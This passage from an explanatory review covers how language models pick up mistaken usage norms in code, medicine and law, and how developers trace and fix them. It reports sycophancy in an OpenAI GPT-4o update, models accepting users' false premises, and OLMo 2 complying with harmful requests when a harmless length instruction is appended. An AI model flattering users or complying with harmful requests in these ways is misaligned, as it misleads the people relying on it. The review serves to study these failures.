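GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, accounts for most of the stale runs. Excluding it, about 10% of Claude's runs and 22% of DeepSeek's were stale. GitHub Actions has no command that fetches the newest version, so the agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a common component whose latest release was 7.0.1. For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used commands that look up the version for them. The Maven results fit this pattern, with Claude consulting the online registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. Current models still tend to recall old versions, but this does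 little harm when the agent checks for the latest one.

Sharma and colleagues' own tool checks every version against the registry and blocks the agent from saving an outdated one. With it, Claude ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it first wrote an outdated version, and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. These results measure the version number, not whether the finished program worked. Whether the latest release is the correct choice also depends on the developer's norm. Both agents sometimes chose an older release for compatibility, and some teams deliberately wait a few days before installing an update. But Sharma and colleagues cite research in which systems with outdated packages were four times as likely to have security problems.

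Upgrading an existing project is harder than starting a new one. In *Update from Hell* (2026), agents had to repair 203 projects after a package upgrade. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in the Copilot CLI tool, repaired 100, while the same model repaired only 70 in Claude Code. The software around a model can therefore affect its success as much as a new training run might.

### Medicine

Medical words can mean something different to the patient who reads them. A "negative" test result is usually good news, but "negative" means something bad in most other contexts. One participant in *Patient Recommendations for the Content and Design of Electronic Returns*, an interview study about genetic test results, described an "immediate gut-wrenching reaction" to the word. *The TouCAN Codebook*, a scheme for labelling misunderstandings between doctors and patients, has a separate category for everyday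 words with a special medical meaning. Patients can recognise such words and still misunderstand them, as *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon* reports for "fracture" and "benign". It also cites a survey of 128 adults who received written results after an endoscopy, in which 46% said they didn't understand the results.

A model that writes "your biopsy was negative" uses "negative" as a doctor would, but may frighten the patient. Adding "which means we found no cancer" keeps the clinical meaning and removes the ambiguity. Under a written rule in *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical evaluation, raters mark terminology as faulty if it is incorrect or misleading, but not if it uses common lay terms that preserve the meaning. Raters must still know the clinical meaning to apply this rule. A separate question asks whether poor wording makes the answer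 hard to understand.

Training on more medical text doesn't teach a model which words patients know, and may make it worse at judging this. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that UltraMedical, a medically trained model, labelled "elevated", "consumption" and "vaccination" as jargon because they appeared in health records, while a general model classified them correctly. UltraMedical probably made these errors because most of the terms in its training examples were specialised, so it learned to rely more on the context than on the word.

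Clinical shorthand has the opposite problem, since doctors use it constantly but it hardly appears on the web. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether models could expand 100 abbreviations from one hospital's discharge notes. "AVSS", which means "afebrile, vital signs stable", occurred 10,766 times in the notes, but the researchers estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a corpus of more than two trillion tokens, revealed its meaning. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it right. Overall, Claude answered 96% correctly, compared with 54% for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and 71% for one with 65 billion.

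On a second, larger set of abbreviations, accuracy rose with the estimated number of documents explaining each one (correlations of 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model). The number of online explanations was barely correlated with how often the hospital used the abbreviation (0.15). A developer who checks only how common a term is on the web will therefore misjudge how much clinicians need it.

These abbreviations also show why a corpus needs several kinds of source. "BM" can mean bone marrow or breast milk. Among the documents Jia and colleagues sampled, 92% of those using it for bone marrow were research publications, while 56% of those using it for breast milk came from patient forums. A quality filter that favoured journals over forums would remove most of the evidence that "BM" can mean breast milk.

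Training on clinical notes seems to help. MeLLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model, answered 84% of the questions correctly, compared with 61% for the LLaMA 2 model it was built from. But its developers had trained it on notes from the collection that supplied the test's abbreviations, which gave it an unusual advantage. Medical versions of the newer LLaMA 3 models did no better than the originals.

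Medical knowledge changes too, so text about it often goes out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collects 512 questions on which a systematic review (a structured summary of all the research on a question) reversed or revised an earlier verdict. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help a little. When eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", they gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

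That is weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than it appears. A model that picked one of the three answers at random would give the outdated one a third of the time. A model that always answered "not enough information" would give the outdated answer to 46% of the questions, because that was often the verdict until better evidence arrived. Vladika and colleagues also found that older reviews appear more often in Dolma, which they suggest could make a model remember them better. This is the same mechanism as for deprecated functions. But OLMo 2, the model they link to that corpus, was one of only two that matched the new verdicts better than the old ones.

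Giving the model the new guideline should remove the problem of old training text. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,709 changes to clinical recommendations. Each of 14 models received the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. A language model then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included every relevant part of the change.

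| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

In these failures, models more often left out a condition or gave the wrong strength of recommendation than repeated the old advice. More than 40% of Qwen3-4B's answers were incomplete, but only 5.9% kept outdated content, and another measure found a mixture of old and new in 4.5%. An instruction to prioritize the new evidence cut outdated content to 4.3% but left full inclusion almost unchanged, at 59.3%.

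Outdated content was most common where the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of its advice, at 10.7%, compared with 3.0% where it had added a new recommendation. A change in strength or certainty may involve only a few words. In many guidelines, "we recommend" marks strong advice and "we suggest" marks weaker advice. It is correct to use the two interchangeably in conversation, as most people do, but a model that does so when reporting a guideline misstates how strong the advice is.

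Two clinicians checked 300 of the answers and found that 52.0% fully included the change. Of the 144 that didn't, 61 were clinically wrong. The clinicians agreed on full inclusion 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Their agreement was much higher than that of the psychiatrists who scored empathy and harm, and higher than that of the HealthBench physicians. They had a written recommendation to compare each answer with, which probably made the judgment easier. However, both came from surgical specialties, and this kind of test doesn't measure whether experts agree with the guideline itself.

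### Law

A legal *term of art* has a fixed technical meaning, which may hold only in one legal system. "Consideration" means thoughtfulness in everyday English, but in English contract law it means something of value that one party gives in return for the other's promise, and without it the promise usually isn't binding. Scots law has no such requirement. The same question about a promise made for nothing in return can therefore need different answers for users in London and Edinburgh, and the model can't learn from more training text which user is asking.

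Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested what models do when this information is missing. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", without naming a country. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each prompt in English and in Chinese under three sets of instructions, which gave 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer assumed. A second person independently labelled 150 of them, and the two agreed well (kappa 0.78).

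With no added instructions, about 24% of answers to English prompts assumed US rules, and most of the rest compared countries or stayed general. About 51% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. When the instructions asked for a single best answer, the US share for English prompts rose to 74.5%, while the Chinese share for Chinese prompts hardly changed, at 53.3%. The direction was the same in all seven models, regardless of their developers' country.

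The models may have learned this from text in which English legal terms usually occur alongside American institutions, or from raters, and the study can't separate the two. The study does show the effect of rewarding direct answers. A rater who prefers a definite reply to "that depends on where you live" will push the model towards the behaviour seen in the single-answer condition. The prompts were also shorter than most real questions, which often contain clues about the country. Wang and Suresh measured whose rules the model assumed, but not whether it used the legal terms correctly.

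Other legal words are supposed to have their ordinary meaning. Many American judges begin with what a word in a statute means to the public, which is why the Supreme Court classified the tomato as a vegetable. For these words, the expert's rule is to follow common usage, which reverses the usual relationship between experts and the majority. A model trained on billions of ordinary sentences might therefore seem ideal for finding a word's ordinary meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that Judge Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Supporters of the method say it approximates the majority's reading better than a dictionary or a judge's intuition does.

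The objections follow from how developers train such models. The corpus over-represents people who write online, and the filters then favour some of them. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) recounts that when a judge asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it mentioned only the sled. It left out the knitted hat that the word refers to in parts of the American South. Training on raters' feedback also changes the model after it is trained on the corpus, so its answer isn't a direct measurement of how people use the word.

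A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) argues that large-scale pretraining does not prepare models for this work, and cites evidence that their judgments are highly sensitive to phrasing. *Speaking of Language* (2026) finds that the strongest models are less sensitive than smaller ones and agree with people to some extent, but still give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. The yes-or-no format may itself be the problem, because it can hide disagreement. Suppose an ordinance bans vehicles from a park and 60% of people (an invented figure) would call an ambulance a vehicle. Answering "yes" reports the majority's view but leaves out a large minority. A court has to choose between the two readings, but a model that only reports usage doesn't.

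### Which correction suits each domain

Models can learn most of standard grammar from ordinary text, and native speakers are the right people to check the rest. They don't need professional training, so this is the only one of the four domains where a crowd can be the expert panel, provided that its members speak the variety in question. For dialect, there is better evidence that reward models are biased than that any particular remedy works. The obvious first step is to use raters who speak the dialect, but it is not yet known whether they would choose answers written in it.

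In programming, the evidence is strongest for automatic checks, especially those that use a current source such as a package registry. Adding more code from the web can make the problem worse, because most of it may follow an older rule. Documentation helps if the agent also runs the code it writes. The evidence for automatic checks is much weaker for security and readability, because none of these experiments tested whether the resulting code was safe or easy to maintain.

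In medicine, different problems need different sources of correction. Clinical notes can teach a model shorthand that web text lacks, though the best evidence for this comes from a test that favoured the model. For current guidance, the written guideline is a better source, along with clinicians who check that the model's answer keeps every condition. Patients can best judge whether they understood the result, but there is too little evidence to say whether training on their ratings would improve a model's wording without making it less accurate.

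For law, the evidence supports a written rule that the model should ask for the jurisdiction or state which one it has assumed. A developer can enforce this with a rubric, because a judge model only has to check whether the answer asks for or names a jurisdiction. There isn't enough evidence to say how best to teach legal terms of art. Lawyers from each jurisdiction are the natural choice to teach them, but exam scores and studies of ordinary meaning don't show how many lawyers a developer would need or how often they would agree.

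## Finding and correcting a wrongly learned norm

Suppose a finished chat model misdefines the p-value in 79% of its answers. (All the p-value figures here are invented, as before.) The model could have learned the wrong definition from the corpus, the raters or a reward meant for some other purpose. The developer has to find the source before trying to correct the error, because a correction aimed at the wrong one may achieve little.

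### Measuring the departure from human usage

To find a wrongly learned norm, the developer first compares the model's usage with people's. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend using human text of the same register and purpose, because an encyclopedia article and a support conversation follow different norms. They also recommend looking for suspicious words in one set of answers and counting them in another, because a word may be frequent in the first set only by chance. The developer should also record the model's exact version and the time of each test, because a company can replace a model without renaming it, as Xiaomi did in September 2026 with one that kept repeating the same tool calls.

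A high count doesn't prove that a usage is wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore propose two rates:

I = answers that contain the usage / all answers

U = answers that contain an unwarranted use of it / all answers

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers about medicine contain "significant", and 50 of those use it for a large effect that nobody tested statistically. Then I, the share of answers containing the word, is 20%, and U, the share misusing it, is 5%. A developer who looked only at I might remove the word from the 150 answers that use it properly.

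*Not X, but When* describes how to decide whether a use of the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" is warranted. The annotator first checks whether the use is defective, for instance because it rejects something true or attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it, then asks whether anything in the context suggests X and whether rejecting X adds information. "The bottleneck is not the CPU but the disk" helps someone whose computer stayed slow after a CPU upgrade. The contrast is unnecessary if nothing has suggested that the CPU is the bottleneck, or if the answer has already ruled it out.

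Of 307 uses of the construction by five commercial models, only four were defective, but 52.8% were unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of the 33 uses by people. With so few human examples, the difference is only about twice its standard error. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned the labels, subject to a later audit. Still, the result suggests that a developer who banned the construction would lose nearly half of the models' uses for no reason.

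### Locating the stage, the reward and the context

The developer can then compare *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training. In *Not X, but When*, all five open model families used the construction more after supervised fine-tuning, and the two with a later checkpoint used it even more after direct preference optimization. But most of these models still used it less than people do, so the increases don't explain the excess in commercial models.

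Comparing two checkpoints isolates the effect of one training stage only if no other stage lies between them. Juzek and Ward's study of Llama did not meet this condition. Later stages can also change a habit they didn't create. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked quirks that Tülu 3, an open model family, had learned from its example answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some quirks and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but the quirks generally persisted.

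A developer can test a reward signal by changing only the usage in question in an answer and scoring both versions. *Not X, but When* did this with five public reward models, comparing "not X but Y" with "Y, not X". Where the correction was unnecessary, three models scored "not X but Y" higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons, ignoring ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth preferred "Y, not X". The three models' preference persisted in pairs that another model had rated equal in general quality.

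In public preference data, the share of answers with the construction was also higher among preferred answers than among rejected ones, by 14.7% in one collection and 26.5% in another. These are correlations, so the researchers propose retraining models on pairs of answers that differ only in the construction to test whether such preferences cause the habit.

Varying the context can reveal a failure that a single prompt would miss. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests but sometimes complied when the same request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Similarly, the developer could ask the model to define a p-value in formal and in casual English. Misuse rates near 15% and 54%, as in the earlier example of source inference, would suggest that the model has learned both usages and uses one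 or the other depending on register.

### Recognising a mistake and avoiding it

A model may be able to identify a mistake and still make it. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models on judging and producing appropriate language. In one task, a model chose between words such as "the" and "a" to complete a German sentence, and separately judged whether the completed sentence was appropriate. Across three tasks, many models were more accurate at judging language than at producing it. Judging an item correctly also didn't reliably predict that the model would produce the right answer to it.

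The gap was especially wide for questions with a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" However, the test covered only three models, and some of the gap reflects help from the judging prompt, which stated the false assumption. A model writing an answer had to detect it unaided.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found a similar gap in Minerva-7B, an Italian chat model. They presented false versions of 25 facts in five ways. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted the falsehood for one to four facts, depending on the wording. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model accepted it for 18. The two kinds of prompt ask different questions, so this comparison can't separate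 the effect of the hidden assumption from the effect of the question.

In 25 of the model's 29 errors, its intermediate calculations ranked the correct word among their top ten. Removing the signal for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of those 25 cases and made the answer worse in three. Removing a random signal of the same size restored none.

They also trained a probe that distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy, but removing the signal it relied on restored none of the correct answers. A probe can therefore detect a distinction inside a model without identifying what controls the model's answers.

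Davide and Collovà suggest that Minerva learned to go along with its users from training examples that were mostly in English and from an English-centred reward model. They did not test the base model, so this remains a hypothesis about one small model.

The same failure could affect technical terms. A user might write, "My p-value is 0.03, so there's a 3% chance the drug does nothing. How do I put that in my abstract?" A model that can define a p-value correctly when asked may still polish this sentence without correcting the error.

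Models' judgments also need checking. In *Not X, but When*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compared answers that used the "not X but Y" construction with versions that kept only Y. When nothing in the context called for the construction, Sonnet's average preference for it was 0.630 and GPT's was 0.519, on a scale where 0.5 is a tie. Neither model preferred it noticeably more when the context did call for it. In one judgment, the model called a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi "slightly odd logically" but favoured it because it read smoothly and passionately.

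### Matching causes to tests

These comparisons distinguish the main causes of a wrongly learned norm, although several may operate at once.

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus error | The base model already makes the mistake, especially in text that resembles the faulty sources | Sample the base model and search the corpus for the usage |
| Rater taste | The usage increases in preference training, and preferred answers contain it more often than rejected ones | Show raters and specialists two answers that differ only in the usage |
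| Misdirected reward | The usage increases in reinforcement learning, most of all where one reward applies | Score matched answers with each reward separately, then retrain without the suspect one |
| Averaged experts | The model's answers follow a compromise that none of the experts endorses | Examine each expert's scores and reasons, and train on their labels separately |
| Misread context | The model is right in one setting and wrong in another, or recognises the mistake but makes it anyway | Change one cue at a time, such as register, country or a hidden assumption |

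Suppose the p-value model's rate of misuse is still 33% after training on example answers and rises to 79% only in preference training. If raters also prefer the misuse in matched pairs and statisticians reject it, then the model learned the mistake from the corpus, and the raters' preferences made it the usual answer.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that used several of these comparisons. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to examine its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by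 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

The habit of mentioning goblins grew again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where it occurred. At the time, ChatGPT had a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

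OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. These answers may have differed in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playful writing in general rather than those words in particular.

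The instructions could explain why Nerdy answers contained creatures, but not why other answers did. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. Because the reward applied only with the prompt, the company concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. This is plausible because both settings use the same weights.

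Reusing the model's output could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI used some answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the next model could learn to imitate rewarded answers that mentioned creatures. A search of GPT-5.5's example answers found many goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

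OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, lists creatures that Codex must not mention "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

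If OpenAI's figures are accurate, the habit was concentrated in one personality, and the reward for that personality tended to favour it. The figures are weaker evidence that the reward caused the habit to spread, because another change in training could have increased creature words with and without the prompt at the same time. Mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that would have happened even if the reward were harmless, because the personality's instructions encouraged such language.

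The decisive test would be to train the same model again without the reward, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. It also doesn't say how much the reward favoured creature words or give counts from a model trained after the corrections. Outsiders can count goblins in the models' answers, but none has checked the reward, the training data or the usage figures, which are all private.

### The GPT-4o update and user approval

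A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

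The tests before release missed this. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on 25 April 2025. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

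The ratings measured whether users liked an answer, not whether it was right. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often the updated model made factual mistakes, but other research reviewed by Wu and colleagues links agreeable behaviour to accuracy. In one experiment, researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they endorsed false beliefs more often, although their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

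In experiments with 2,405 people, advice that validated their actions made them more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They still rated the validating assistants higher. A user who believes that a p-value of 0.03 proves a theory may also give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms this belief.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat it as a reason to block a launch. Other developers now report similar tests. Wu and colleagues cite an automated audit that Anthropic ran on its own models, which scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 and its predecessor at 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The scores don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in everyday conversations.

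### Choosing a correction

The p-value model shows why the correction should depend on the diagnosis. Suppose the developer keeps β at 0.1 but can clean the corpus enough to reduce the starting rate to 14%, as in the earlier example of marking good and bad text. The developer can also balance the raters' labels so that they no longer favour either definition.

| Correction | Misuse before preference training | Misuse after |
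|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 79% |
| Cleaner corpus | 14% | 55% |
| Balanced labels | 33% | 33% |
| Both | 14% | 14% |

Cleaning the corpus removes more than half of the misuse before preference training, but the raters' preferences still make the misuse the model's most common answer.

#### Filtering the data

Filtering changes which examples the model learns from, and developers can filter preference pairs as well as documents. Xiao and Aranguri provide the strongest evidence because they retrained the model to test their diagnosis. OLMo 2 had learned from 378,341 preference pairs. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the model's internal activity on the rejected answer from its activity on the preferred one. This gave a list of numbers, d, that represents the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They calculated a similar list, b, for the unwanted change in behaviour and compared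 the two:

score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Many high-scoring pairs were mislabelled, with compliance preferred to refusal. When the researchers removed the 30,000 pairs most closely associated with the behaviour and retrained the model, its rate of harmful responses fell by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, instead of removing them, reduced the rate by 78%, to 1.7%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for a language-model judge.

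This method doesn't need a list of words, but Xiao and Aranguri tested the correction on only one behaviour, and some of that behaviour remained after they removed about 8% of the pairs. Word filters are simpler but less precise. A filter for every creature would have removed legitimate mentions of frogs along with the goblins.

#### Changing the reward

Removing a reward affects later training but doesn't undo what the model has already learned. To correct GPT-4o quickly, OpenAI had to go back to an earlier model. That ended the immediate problem but doesn't show how well retraining with better rewards would have worked. In the goblin case, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so even a large improvement in later models would not show which correction caused it.

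A developer who removes a reward also loses its benefits. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so reducing the weight of user ratings may be better than discarding them. For an overused construction, *Not X, but When* recommends a training signal that depends on whether the context calls for it. This would preserve the useful cases, but the reward models and judges in that study did not identify them reliably enough to provide such a signal.

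#### Training on written rules

Developers can also write the norm down and train the model to follow it. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and developers train the model on the revised answers. A model then chooses which of two answers better follows the principles, and these choices become preference data. In *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, the model learns from examples of reasoning that refer to written rules, so that it recalls and applies the relevant rule before answering. Unlike a rubric, which usually lists what one answer should contain, a general rule can cover many prompts.

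One rule for the p-value might be, "Do not call a p-value the probability that the null hypothesis is true." Helping the user who wanted to put this mistake in an abstract would require a second rule, that the model should correct misuse in the user's own text.

Researchers developed both methods mainly to make models safer, and the best-known tests concern harmful requests, so the evidence that the methods improve word usage is indirect. Sieker and Zarrieß's findings suggest that they might, since a model that judges usage better than it produces it could improve its answers by training on its own criticisms. This would fail wherever the model misjudges the usage, as the two judges did with unnecessary corrections.

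Other rewards can also outweigh a written rule. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. When the company designed rewards, it considered both whether answers complied with the Model Spec and whether users liked them. A developer therefore has to test the fully trained model to see whether it follows the rule.

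#### Adding an instruction to the prompt

The quickest correction is an instruction in the prompt, which changes what the model writes without changing its weights. OpenAI used this correction in both cases. The company says the new instructions for GPT-4o reduced much of the harm before the rollback, but it gives no measurements.

The correction lasts only while the instruction is present. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins. An instruction in one product also doesn't change how the model behaves elsewhere. Wu and colleagues warn that a list of banned words can change the wording of an answer without changing the judgment behind it. A model told never to write "great question" could still agree with a false claim, and one told to avoid "probability that the null hypothesis is true" could instead write "chance that the drug does nothing".

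### Model-written text as training data

If developers don't correct a model's habit, it can return in the text that later models learn from. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which estimates that researchers used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts published in 2024. The estimate is based on sudden increases in certain words, so it can't identify which abstracts a model helped write or measure how much of each it wrote.

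Models can make people's writing more uniform too. Another study in the review, of more than 880,000 texts, found that variation in the complexity of writing fell by 21% to 50% when models rewrote it. Trends in published text are harder to attribute to models. Variation in scientific preprints had started to fall before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while variation in Reddit posts fell sharply afterwards.

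In a third study, models changed the meaning of authors' text even when instructed to correct only grammar. For example, an edit from "no significant difference" to "no meaningful difference" would read well but turn a statistical result into a claim about importance.

These studies measure people's use of models in writing, but don't show how much model-written text ends up in pretraining corpora. In post-training, developers often use model-written text deliberately. For example, twenty language models supplied the answers in OLMo 2's preference data, and GPT-4o graded them. A mistake those models share, or a preference in GPT-4o's grading, can therefore pass directly to the model trained on that data.

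Suppose the uncorrected p-value model writes 200 of the 1,000 passages in the next corpus, and people write the other 800. The model misuses the term in 79% of its passages, and people still misuse it in 45% of theirs. The overall rate of misuse therefore rises to 52%, making it the majority usage.

The earlier quality filter would no longer help much, because the model's mistakes also appear in formal text. If the filter keeps 80% of the model's passages, 47% of the filtered corpus contains the misuse. But a model that expert raters had corrected to a 6% rate of misuse would lower the rate in the next corpus, before filtering, from 45% to 37%.

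Developers can limit the problem by recording which training text came from models and checking it separately for known mistakes. They also need a baseline of human-written text, such as the 2020 abstracts in Juzek and Ward's study. But old text can't settle every question about current usage, such as which function a library's maintainers now recommend.
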